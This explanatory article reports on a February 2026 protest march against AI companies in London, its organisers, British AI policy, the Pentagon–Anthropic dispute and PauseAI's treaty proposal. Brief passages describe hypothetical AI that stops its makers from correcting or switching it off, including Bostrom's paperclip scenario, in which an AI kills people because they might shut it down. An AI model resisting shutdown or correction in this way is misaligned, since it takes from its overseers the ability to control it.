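# The February 2026 march against AI in King's Cross, London

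## Who organised the King's Cross march, and what were they responding to?

On Saturday 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google to protest against how such companies develop artificial intelligence. Two British campaign groups led the march. PauseAI UK wants work on the most advanced AI to stop until its makers know how to keep it safe. Pull the Plug campaigns on the harm AI already does, and wants the public to decide how Britain uses it. The organisers billed the event as the March Against the Machines and called it the largest protest yet about AI, though the crowd was tiny for a London demonstration. PauseAI has since drawn about 1,000 people in London, on 21 November 2026. The alliance was unusual because the two groups came from camps that had spent years arguing over which dangers of AI deserve attention.

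### The AI safety and AI ethics camps

Frontier AI is the industry's name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In early 2026 that meant the newest models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A halt to frontier development would leave existing models on sale. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody had built it by the time of the march, but PauseAI complained that the leading companies were racing to do so.

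According to *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's report from the march, critics of AI often fall into one of two camps. The AI safety camp worries mainly about loss of control and human extinction. It argues that because developers train a model on vast amounts of data instead of writing its rules line by line, they cannot simply read off what it will aim at. People can manage a model's faults while they can still correct it or switch it off, but a system that could out-think its makers might stop them from doing either. Because each company also fears that a rival will build such a system first, the camp tends to favour a pause that binds everyone.

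The AI ethics camp focuses on people whom AI has already hurt or soon will, including illustrators whose pictures were used as training data without their consent, workers under automated management, and people whose faces appear in deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of a real person). This camp blames particular companies and the governments that leave them unregulated. The remedies it favours are fairly ordinary: copyright, privacy and labour law, and some democratic say over AI.

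Much of the quarrel between ethics and safety campaigners is about which dangers get attention. Ethics campaigners complain that talk of extinction draws ministers and money towards a speculative danger, and flatters the companies by making their products sound almost omnipotent. Safety campaigners reply that a threat to everyone matters more than other harms even if its probability is modest. Some of them also distrust broad coalitions, because they think crowds complaining about chatbots lead the public to picture today's tools instead of something far more capable.

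Each remedy would also leave the other problem unsolved. Halting new frontier models would not stop deepfakes, because existing models are good enough to make them, and a company that had paid for its data could still build a superintelligence under tougher copyright law. But the two diagnoses are compatible. Frieda Lurken, one of Pull the Plug's founders, told Transformer that "there's good points on both sides" and that campaigners need not play them off against each other.

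### The organisers

PauseAI began in 2023. Its British chapter started that year with a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office. The campaigner Alistair Stewart organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Miller and Matilda da Rui, the chapter's deputy director, hosted the sign-up page for the King's Cross march.

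The wider PauseAI organisation is a federation that says it is active in more than 14 countries. PauseAI Global gives new national chapters their initial funding and coordinates them. Each chapter is supposed to become a separate legal body and raise its own funds. PauseAI US operates independently. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, worked in the AI industry for twelve years before leaving over the dangers, according to Real Media, a campaigning news site that covered the march.

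PauseAI UK is cheap to run, at about £100,000 a year including staff, by its own estimate. PauseAI Global had covered the full cost so far but could promise funding only until the end of June 2026. At the time of the march, the chapter therefore had about four months of promised funding left and needed private donors to take over.

Lurken, who had earlier co-founded the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025 with Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI"; the group wants to pull the plug on "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI". It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. These assemblies consist of ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear from experts before they reach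 a view. If ministers refuse, the group says it will set one up itself.

The idea of citizens' assemblies clearly comes from Extinction Rebellion, which includes them in the third of its three standing demands, "Decide Together". In Pull The Plug's sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, the organisers blamed "a few tech companies" for stripping lives of creativity, security and connection, but did not mention extinction. PauseAI had a separate sign-up page with its own demand, aimed at the heads of the AI companies, so people could sign up through either group without agreeing with the other's case.

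It is less clear who the smaller partners were, because accounts of the march list different ones. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) described a coalition of PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and Assemble, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies. Assemble's role is well documented. PauseAI had also named it on the event page before the march, and Real Media reports that it ran the people's assembly that closed the day, an open discussion in a Bloomsbury church for anyone who turned up.

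Mad Youth Organise appears in neither of PauseAI's lists, but in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer who marched writes that Pull the Plug "teamed up with Pause AI and Mad Youth Organise". Mad Youth Organise campaigns on young people's mental health and wants a tax on big technology companies to pay for treatment programmes. The evidence for Blaksox's involvement is weaker. Salleh's *for concern of biocultural regionalists* (2026), a mailing-list repost of a text credited to Extinction Rebellion UK, includes it among five organising groups. Real Media lists it as a supporter, spells its name "Black Sox" and describes it as working for global equity for Africa and the Global South. It seems safest to treat PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug as the organisers, Assemble as the partner that ran the closing discussion, and Mad Youth Organise and Blaksox as supporters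 whose contributions the sources don't specify.

The organisers also said they had the backing of Global Action Plan, an environmental group that coordinated several demonstrations against data centres around Britain the same weekend.

### Why King's Cross, and what British law covered

The organisers chose King's Cross for practical reasons. The district, around two of London's main railway stations, is "where the big tech companies are based", as PauseAI told people who signed up, and a crowd can walk to four of them in an afternoon. PauseAI UK had also started there, with the two-person protest against Google DeepMind in 2023. The route past company offices suited PauseAI's demand, which was addressed to company heads. It suited Pull the Plug's demand less well, because that group was addressing the government, which sits in Westminster, a couple of miles to the south.

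Both groups had reason to complain about the government. Britain had no general law on AI. Regulators instead applied their existing powers in their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office covered personal data, for instance, Ofcom covered online platforms, and the Financial Conduct Authority covered banks and insurers. A bank that used AI to refuse loans would therefore answer to a regulator. But no regulator was responsible for frontier AI as such, so a company could train a more powerful model than any before it without anyone's permission.

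Labour had promised to change this. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, it said it would seek to place requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Computer Weekly's *Will there be a technology policy epiphany in 2026?* recalled that this wording had come to seem "extraordinarily overblown". The expected bill was narrow. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, it would have required companies to give their models to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Ministers delayed the bill because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration, and a senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals" for its contents.

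Ministers then wanted one larger bill covering copyright as well as safety, and the plan was delayed again. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that the bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, possibly in May 2026. On 3 February, in the same month as the march, Hersey (2026) wrote in *In UK’s plan for AI-fueled growth* that the government was planning no dedicated AI legislation, and that the regulatory aims had made the least progress of any part of its year-old AI action plan.

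No law required AI companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models, so testing depended on their agreement. PauseAI UK had already campaigned on this issue. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release.

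On the day of the march, PauseAI complained more broadly that "there has been no new legislation, not even a consultation." That was a fair description of frontier model safety, but too strong a claim about AI in general. The government had consulted on copyright and AI, and was still undecided about what to do. A consultation on "AI growth labs", a scheme for trying out AI products under relaxed rules, had closed on 2 January. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* records that on 6 February, three weeks before the march, a new offence came into force of creating intimate images of a person without consent, including deepfakes, or asking someone else to create them. British lawmakers were dealing with AI one harm at a time, which met some of the ethics camp's demands but almost none of the safety camp's.

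### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The week's biggest AI story was a clash between Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The Washington Times (2026) traces the open clash to reports that American forces had used Claude that month in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

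On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5:01 pm Washington time on Friday to drop the two exceptions or lose the company's contract. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, and to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation believed to have been applied only to foreign firms until then. Amodei refused on Thursday. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since officials were treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*).

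The two sides were closer on the uses themselves than their public dispute suggested. The Pentagon said that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or build weapons that work without human involvement, and that law and policy already barred both. It objected to a supplier setting its own limits on lawful operations. Anthropic said that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The dispute was therefore about who sets the limits when the law is loose or changes.

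Accounts of the march blur the order of the events that followed. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026), President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products about an hour before Friday's deadline, which fell just after 10 pm in London. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI said it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) is timestamped 3:12 am on Saturday, London time. The marchers were due outside OpenAI's office at noon that day.

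OpenAI had accepted a clause allowing its models to be used "for all lawful purposes", wording that Anthropic had refused. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the clause and lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argued that it could enforce these itself because its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety controls, with its own security-cleared staff involved. But the weapons clause forbids AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit depends on the government's own rules. OpenAI replied that the contract holds the government to those rules as they stood at signing. On 2 March the company added stronger wording on surveillance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded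 that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Amodei's refusal came on 26 February, two days before the American and Israeli war on Iran began on the day of the march, although Real Media writes that Anthropic raised its concerns "during Iran strikes". Anthropic's designation had only been announced by the day of the march. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March and Anthropic received notice by email on the 4th, according to the court record as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon made the determination public on the 5th.

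Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the results conflict. A federal judge in California ruled against the government in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one on 25 September, though ABC News noted in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) that the California ruling remained in effect. In late November it was still undecided whether the full appeals court would rehear the case, but Morse thought it likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

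The Pentagon dispute seems to have brought very few people onto the street outside OpenAI. Neither PauseAI nor Pull the Plug mentioned the Pentagon when they invited people to sign up, and PauseAI left it out of its press release on the day. One speaker raised the dispute early on. Transformer's reporter had expected to hear about it in every conversation, but the marchers she asked said they had not been following the story.

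## What happened on 28 February 2026?

The marchers gathered at noon on a cold, windy day outside York House on Pentonville Road, the shared building where OpenAI had its London office. They walked to Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, heard speeches at each stop, and finished in a church hall in Bloomsbury. PauseAI had promised a legal, nonviolent march, planned with the police and suitable for families. The people who wrote about it afterwards described blocked traffic and some fussy security guards, but mentioned no arrests.

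Their accounts differ a lot in tone. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, gives the most detail about the traffic and the guards, but his piece is a comic column in The Spectator, a conservative weekly, and he had clearly come to mock. He calls AI "robots" throughout, even when quoting the host, so his quotations are probably less reliable than his account of what he saw on the street. Real Media sympathised with the march and gives the fullest summaries of the speeches. Transformer's reporter interviewed people as they walked.

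### From Pentonville Road to Meta

The day began with a rally, hosted by a woman whom Transformer names only as Lydia. She is presumably the "charismatic young woman" who, in Evans's account, asked whether the crowd could trust "the tech bros with our data". She told the crowd that they were making history and promised them a hot meal at the end. When she asked who didn't like free food, nobody answered, so she asked again and a few people responded reluctantly.

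Some of the organisers then gave short talks. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, used the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to warn about autonomous weapons. This was probably a shrewd choice of subject. Transformer had seen new research in which Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, found that no other issue was as likely to make the public see AI as a threat. One marcher heard somebody at the protest wrongly say that Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, which it had publicly refused to do two days earlier.

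Tavera also compared the present with the arrival of nuclear weapons. She argued that rival countries had cooperated over a dangerous technology before and could do so again: "states, nations, can choose coordination over competition." This responds to the most common objection to a pause, that whoever stops first will lose to whoever carries on. The precedent is mixed, because treaties have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but the countries that built them first still have them.

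The crowd set off down the hill towards King's Cross station in the bus lane, which Evans says was deliberate. A number 73 bus followed slowly. Near Euston Road, one of the main routes across central London, the march held up three lanes of traffic, and an ambulance with its siren on was stuck for a few minutes. Evans writes that "no one cared" about the ambulance, but he doesn't say how anyone could have let it through. Transformer mentions only that the march briefly stopped the traffic. A cycle-rickshaw carried the loudspeakers at the back, and was probably the vehicle that Transformer's reporter heard blasting Daft Punk, a French duo who performed dressed as robots.

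The march then turned up York Way, which runs north beside the station. (Evans writes that the crowd turned left, but York Way is on the right for anyone coming down Pentonville Road.) There the host taught the crowd a chant in which she shouted "It's not too late" and they answered "To regulate". Evans thought the repetition had turned the marchers themselves into robots.

At Meta's office, six guards in red uniforms lined up across the entrance while their boss walked about, taking photographs and talking on his phone. Lydia reminded the crowd how the same companies had handled social media and asked whether anyone trusted them with the next technology. "Do we trust them to protect our jobs?" she called, then asked the same about data and children. The crowd shouted "no!" each time.

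The first speaker outside Meta called for binding new regulations, though Evans complains that he heard nothing about how anyone would enforce them. A student of about 19 told the crowd that the Pentagon was building winged robots "that can kill without human interference". Rachael Kent, a senior lecturer at King's College London who works on the digital economy, spoke next. Witnesses describe her speech in more detail than any other, but they hardly agree about it.

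Kent had brought a class action against Apple over its App Store prices and won it in 2025. Real Media puts the damages at £1.5 billion for 36 million customers, or about £42 each. She told the marchers that the case proved "even tech monopolies are not above the law". According to Real Media's summary, she also argued that online platforms' algorithms promote whatever attracts attention, and that misleading claims about vaccines or "bio-hacking" attract a lot of it. Platforms therefore profit from spreading these claims, she argued, and have little reason to stop without strong regulation. Kent wanted the government to treat platforms as part of the country's information infrastructure and give regulators the resources to audit algorithms and demand transparency. Regulators would also impose serious penalties when people came to harm.

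Evans remembers a talk about shrinking attention spans that was so dull people started chatting among themselves. Transformer's reporter noticed that it was about corporate power and hardly touched on AI. Kent wasn't talking about the chatbots and image generators that had brought many people there, but the algorithms that choose what people see on social media are also a form of AI, and they have been in use for much longer.

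### Google DeepMind and Google

Between Meta and Google DeepMind the student started another chant: "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die." According to Evans, the marchers took it up enthusiastically. But one marcher, who had come because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone, remembered only a few mentions of extinction all day. Another, hoping to bring the march back to superintelligence, tried a similar rhyme near the front on the way to the church and said it got "some traction". Both chants seem to echo the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The marchers' memories most likely differ because several hundred people were strung out along the street and didn't all hear the same chants. Some chants were just rude about the industry, such as "Techbros, back in the basement!"

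More guards were waiting at DeepMind and told the crowd to move back from the entrance. One of them picked out Evans and made him step back six inches.

Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, spoke here. He asked the marchers to look at one another and said they had come for "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity." He said they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI development should slow down, and he argued that others should take notice when people with such different concerns reach the same conclusion. Such agreement does deserve some attention, but the marchers had answered an invitation to a protest against AI companies, so it was no surprise that they wanted those companies to slow down. "Slow down" can also mean anything from a global treaty to a tougher copyright law.

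Fournes also said that leaving the AI industry was the only thing he could do "as a decent human being". Real Media reports that he has little hope of lobbying the companies and prefers to encourage whistleblowers and persuade the public that working in AI is antisocial. This is somewhat at odds with PauseAI's demand at the march, which asked the heads of those companies to make a public promise. The two approaches could still work together if the real aim was to embarrass the companies and make it harder for them to recruit.

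Tom Stoneham, a professor of philosophy at the University of York, compared the electricity sought for new data centres with Britain's peak demand. The energy regulator, Ofgem, had recently said that developers of about 140 proposed data centres wanted 50 gigawatts in total. Britain's demand had peaked at 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that February. If developers built all 140 and ran them at full power, peak demand would more than double. However, developers can ask for a grid connection and never build anything, so 50 gigawatts is not a forecast. Real Media also raises the concern that data centres with priority in the queue for connections will delay wind and solar schemes already waiting.

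Stoneham is almost certainly the "energy guru" in Evans's column, who told the crowd that automation would mean more fossil fuels and more nuclear power. The crowd booed and whistled at both. Evans places this speech outside DeepMind, but another marcher remembers only one talk at DeepMind, which would have been Fournes's, and two at Google, so Stoneham may have spoken at the final office.

At least one speaker outside Google praised an AI app, Merlin, which identifies birds by their song. This annoyed a birdwatcher in the crowd, who felt people should learn birdsong from old cassettes and the old men in bird hides.

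The companies' staff heard little of this. The blogger sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, pointed out that the organisers had sent people past a row of offices on a Saturday, "when the offices were closed and nobody was about". Apart from the guards, hardly anyone from the companies was there, but "nobody" is an exaggeration, since the march held up traffic and diners in an expensive burger restaurant stopped eating to stare. sayyesdono conceded that the march might still have built solidarity among people who were already keen.

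### Placards and mood

The marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone estimated that PauseAI had supplied about half of the placards, which were orange and black with slogans such as "if you can't steer, don't race". He thought about a third came from Pull the Plug, some with the group's name and others with just a picture of a sad-looking electrical socket. The rest were homemade.

Placards don't reliably show which group had drawn people to the march, because PauseAI's people were handing theirs out at the start. Another marcher guessed from the online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had attracted about three people for every one who came through PauseAI, and he thought what he saw on the day was consistent with this. Both figures are only careful guesses, but if they are roughly right, quite a few people who came through Pull the Plug were carrying PauseAI's slogans.

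The volunteer who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's account said the placards "weren't anti-technology". She felt the marchers were asking for a pause so people could decide together what to build. That describes the printed placards well enough, but some of the homemade ones were much less thoughtful. One obscenely cursed AI in general, and another showed a pig with the ChatGPT logo under its tail. Someone also handed out leaflets against designer babies, a cause with no obvious connection to the march.

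Will Douglas Heaven, who wrote about the march for MIT Technology Review in March 2026, found the mood pleasant rather than angry. The friendlier witnesses agreed. When a few passers-by had to cut through the column, one called out that they were just crossing, not counter-protesting. Evans was the only witness who saw "tired, hungry, miserable activists".

### Who came, and why

Three friends who write and illustrate picture books came to the march together. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She told Transformer that AI companies were "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". Scraping means copying material from the internet automatically and in bulk, which is how developers collect much of their training data. One of her friends worried about a time when people would no longer need to make art at all.

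A musician called Andy suggested a sort of licensing scheme instead of a complete ban, under which people could use AI only for legitimate purposes. Transformer didn't report who he thought should decide what counted as legitimate. His idea fit with what several marchers told the reporter, which was that people mostly use AI for trivial things, such as making memes. Some also feared that relying on it would harm people's ability to think. Someone who sees so little benefit in AI could think that even modest harms outweigh it, without believing in superintelligence.

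Callum Burns-Curd was closer to PauseAI's usual supporters. He has a master's degree in computational intelligence and doubted that any existing model could cause a catastrophe, but the speed of progress had alarmed him. Asked for his main concern, he mentioned being turned into a paperclip. This refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which somebody tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI kills people, without malice, because they might switch it off and because it could make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies. "I'm not a luddite," Burns-Curd said, "but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

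A chemistry researcher was there too, as was a man who worked in finance and had come along with his roommate.

The environment probably came up most often. Transformer's reporter heard repeatedly about data centres and the water they use. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer heard the same, and teachers, artists, writers and programmers told her they were worried about jobs. She also met people who disliked having AI introduced into their workplaces, schools and public services without being asked whether they wanted it.

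One of her conversations may explain why data centres came up so often. A man in his thirties who had seen the march going past joined her and asked about her biggest fears. She thought first of war and surveillance, but those seemed hard to explain to a stranger mid-march, so she started with the energy and water that data centres need. Other marchers may have done the same when a reporter stopped them. If so, the interviews would overstate how many people came mainly because of the environment.

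The man was a lawyer who used AI every day to draft documents. "It writes better than me sometimes," he told her. He asked whether she worried about her son's job prospects, then admitted he was worried about his own.

### The people's assembly

The march ended at St George the Martyr, a church in Queen Square, about a mile south of the tech offices. Volunteers served free food, which was hot and vegan according to the Extinction Rebellion account and steamed rice according to Evans. Assemble then ran the people's assembly for those who stayed.

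Pull the Plug's sign-up form had invited people to discuss "what we want a world with AI to look like". Participants sat in small groups at a dozen or so tables, each with a facilitator, and discussed first what worried them about AI and then what they thought should be done about it. Each table chose one person to summarise its discussion for the whole room. Nobody signalled to these speakers when their time was up, and some ran over. Finally, one person summarised what the tables had reported.

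At one table, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. If the other tables were about the same size, roughly 70 people took part, which fits Real Media's "dozens" and means that most of the marchers had gone home. PauseAI's press release called the event "citizens' assembly-style", but the participants had chosen to come on a march against AI companies, so their views don't show what the wider public thinks.

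The method also hid how many people held each view. At the evenly split table, the person reporting back mentioned extinction first and then a long list of other concerns, so the view of half the table became one item among many. The final summary also put extinction first in a long list. A show of hands would have preserved the numbers, but it would probably have divided a coalition that had only just come together.

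Asking for points that everyone could accept had the different drawback of favouring small ones. One table reported that all its members thought users should be able to hide the AI chat buttons that have appeared in apps such as WhatsApp.

Real Media, whose account is the more enthusiastic, says the participants "developed a strategy for action and movement-building", which Pull the Plug would promote over the following months. It doesn't say what the strategy was. The marcher from the evenly split table didn't remember a strategy, though he admits he had mostly stopped listening by the end. He had the impression that the final summary was supposed to go to some level of government, but wasn't sure which.

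## What did the organisers demand?

The organisers had two main demands. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to say they would stop if their rivals did. Pull the Plug wanted the British government to hand decisions about AI to citizens' assemblies. The coalition put both demands to ministers in a joint statement, which MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarised on the Monday after the march.

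### The pause in principle

PauseAI's sign-up page asked the head of every AI company to "publicly state their support for a pause in principle". This support was conditional on every other player pausing at the same time, and on independent auditors monitoring whether each company and country was honouring an international treaty. A chief executive could therefore make the statement without changing what the company did until somebody negotiated that treaty.

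PauseAI's publicity sometimes stated the demand less precisely. Its press release opened by saying the marchers wanted company heads to "publicly support a pause in the development of advanced AI", without mentioning the conditions. A reader who stopped there could easily have thought the marchers were asking OpenAI to halt development alone.

The demand covered every company, but PauseAI focused mainly on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It told people signing up that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed and that the other two had yet to do so.

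Hassabis had made the remark at Davos on 20 January 2026, less than six weeks before the march, in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. She asked whether he would advocate pausing work on bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to do the same. "I think so," he replied, according to a transcript that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

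He then described an AI equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. Scientists would work there with philosophers and economists on "the final steps" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The plan is to complete AGI carefully, and PauseAI is wary of such projects. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group warns that a central laboratory would be "a single point of failure" and says countries should discuss one only after they have paused.

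Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and he thought international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". He had already argued in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that AI rules work only when most nations accept them, and compared the difficulty to climate policy.

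PauseAI was right that Hassabis had accepted the basic idea, but "one down" overstated his commitment. Chang didn't ask him about auditors or a treaty, and "I think so" was a weak pledge. One marcher who supported the demand wished he had been more committed. Wright complained that the answer had been easy to give because nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis went further in July 2026, calling for government oversight and potentially a mandatory pause, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

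### What a conditional promise is worth

PauseAI thinks AI companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone acts sensibly but ends up worse off. As an illustration, two companies, A and B, might each rank the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A carries on | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

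A does better by carrying on, whatever B does. If B stops, A gets 4 instead of 3, because it has the market to itself. If B carries on, A gets 2 instead of 1, because it avoids falling behind. The same is true for B, so both carry on and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by stopping together.

A conditional promise removes the two outcomes in which one company stops alone. If A says "I'll stop if you do, and if we can both check", B cannot gain by letting A stop and then racing ahead. That leaves the companies to choose between 3 each and 2 each. If B refuses, A carries on and loses nothing. If B agrees and then cheats, A loses whatever ground B gains before an auditor notices, so the promise carries little risk only if the checking is quick and reliable.

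This assumes that each company would rather stop together than race. A company that expects to win, and thinks it can keep its AI under control, might prefer the race, and then no auditor could persuade it to stop. The demand is still useful in that case, because a chief executive who refused even the conditional promise would find it harder to blame his rivals for the race.

But Wright's complaint applies to anyone who does make it. A chief executive who never intended to stop could safely say the words while no treaty was in prospect. Saying them could still be of some use, because it would give governments evidence that the industry would accept a treaty and make it more embarrassing for the company to lobby against one later.

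*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four arrangements built around tests for dangerous capabilities. In the first and loosest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a shared auditor tests every developer's models. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A pause in principle is weaker than all four because it has no specific trigger. The paper also warns that competitors might break antitrust law by agreeing to pause together, so even three sincere chief executives might need governments to act first.

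Taken literally, the condition that every other player must pause also lets a single company or country release everyone else from the promise. PauseAI's documents differ on how much this matters. *Theory of Change* says the group doesn't expect any single company or country to pause. But *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a ban in the United States, or even just California, could halt the most advanced work, because China and others "seem pretty far behind" and could join later. At Davos, Hassabis put Chinese companies "maybe only six months" behind, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). If he was right, an American ban would have halted the most advanced work for about half a year.

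PauseAI's *FAQ* replies that China already regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country, and that a government so keen on control has good reason to fear AI it can't control. Strict rules for chatbots don't show that China would give up a strategic technology, but critics who assume it would refuse any American offer haven't shown that it would.

### PauseAI's treaty proposal

The treaty would create an international AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to train models above a certain size, and again to release them. PauseAI (2025) would forbid training a general AI model past any of three limits unless its developer could guarantee its safety:

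- a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training
- 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training
- an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge

In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) had set the third limit at the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU, so the two versions set the limit at about the same level. The leading models had passed that level well before the march, so the treaty would have stopped frontier development at once.

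PauseAI UK leaves the detailed drafting to groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a ceiling of 10^24 operations, a tenth of PauseAI's, and would have governments monitor anything above 10^22.

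Both plans rely on chips, because chip factories are much harder to copy than software. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips costing $10,000 each, or $250 million in all. Very few companies can supply such hardware. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures roughly 90% of modern AI chips. Nvidia's position is weaker than PauseAI sometimes suggests, since Google designs its own AI chips.

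ASML's machines have remote kill switches, so PauseAI writes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". Those switches could stop factories making new chips, but they wouldn't affect the chips already in data centres. Inspectors would have to find and monitor those. PauseAI lists ten ways to do so and acknowledges their faults. Satellites can detect a data centre by its heat, unless it is underground. Chips could report their location, but their owners might fake the signal. Inspections work well if the host country lets the inspectors in.

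Even then, it is hard to tell harmless AI work from the dangerous kind, as Scher (2025) concedes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post about another proposal, suggests that an international body should carry out inspections, since rival states would be suspicious of each other's inspectors. Governments would still have to enforce the rules. PauseAI thinks economic sanctions might be enough against a country that broke them, but that military intervention "might be necessary in extreme cases". The sign-up page for the march didn't mention this.

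The pause would have no fixed length. PauseAI contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months. Development would resume once there was "broad consensus" that people knew how to do it safely and democratically. Elsewhere the group asks for "provably safe" AI, which is a very different test, because experts might reach a consensus without a proof, and nobody knows how to prove that a large model is safe. PauseAI accepts that the problem of making AI safe may have no solution, in which case the pause would be permanent.

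The agency would decide whether developers had met the test. The April 2026 version, quoted in a database entry for PauseAI (2026), adds a veto that would let a large enough group of countries block the release of a superhuman AI even if it was safe. These countries could also object to its instructions or the values its makers had given it. According to PauseAI UK, countries that expected to miss out on AI's benefits could use the veto to demand a fair share. Democracies could also use it if they believed an authoritarian government would use AI to oppress its own people.

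### The main objections to a pause

Training keeps getting cheaper, which may be the most serious problem for any plan based on chips. PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose's estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $6 million after ten years and $400,000 after twenty, even without better algorithms. PauseAI expects that somebody could eventually train a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars. It therefore proposes restricting hardware improvements too, along with the publication of more efficient training methods. It admits that the restriction on publication would be harder to enforce. It compares this ban to laws against child abuse images, but those images have no legitimate use, whereas an efficient training method would also help people build the small models that PauseAI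 wants to keep legal.

Tan, commenting on an online forum, raised a related problem. Developers increasingly improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, so limits on training might miss much of the progress. PauseAI's limit on capabilities is meant to cover such improvements, but the group concedes that developers can't easily predict a model's abilities before training it.

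A ban might also drive the work underground. PauseAI replies that a frontier data centre needs too much power and too many traceable chips to hide, and that companies would lose their commercial reason to build one. It thinks private groups would need at least a decade to catch up in secret. This argument is fairly convincing for private groups, but much less so for a large state that already owns the chips. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, one of the treaties PauseAI cites as a precedent, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

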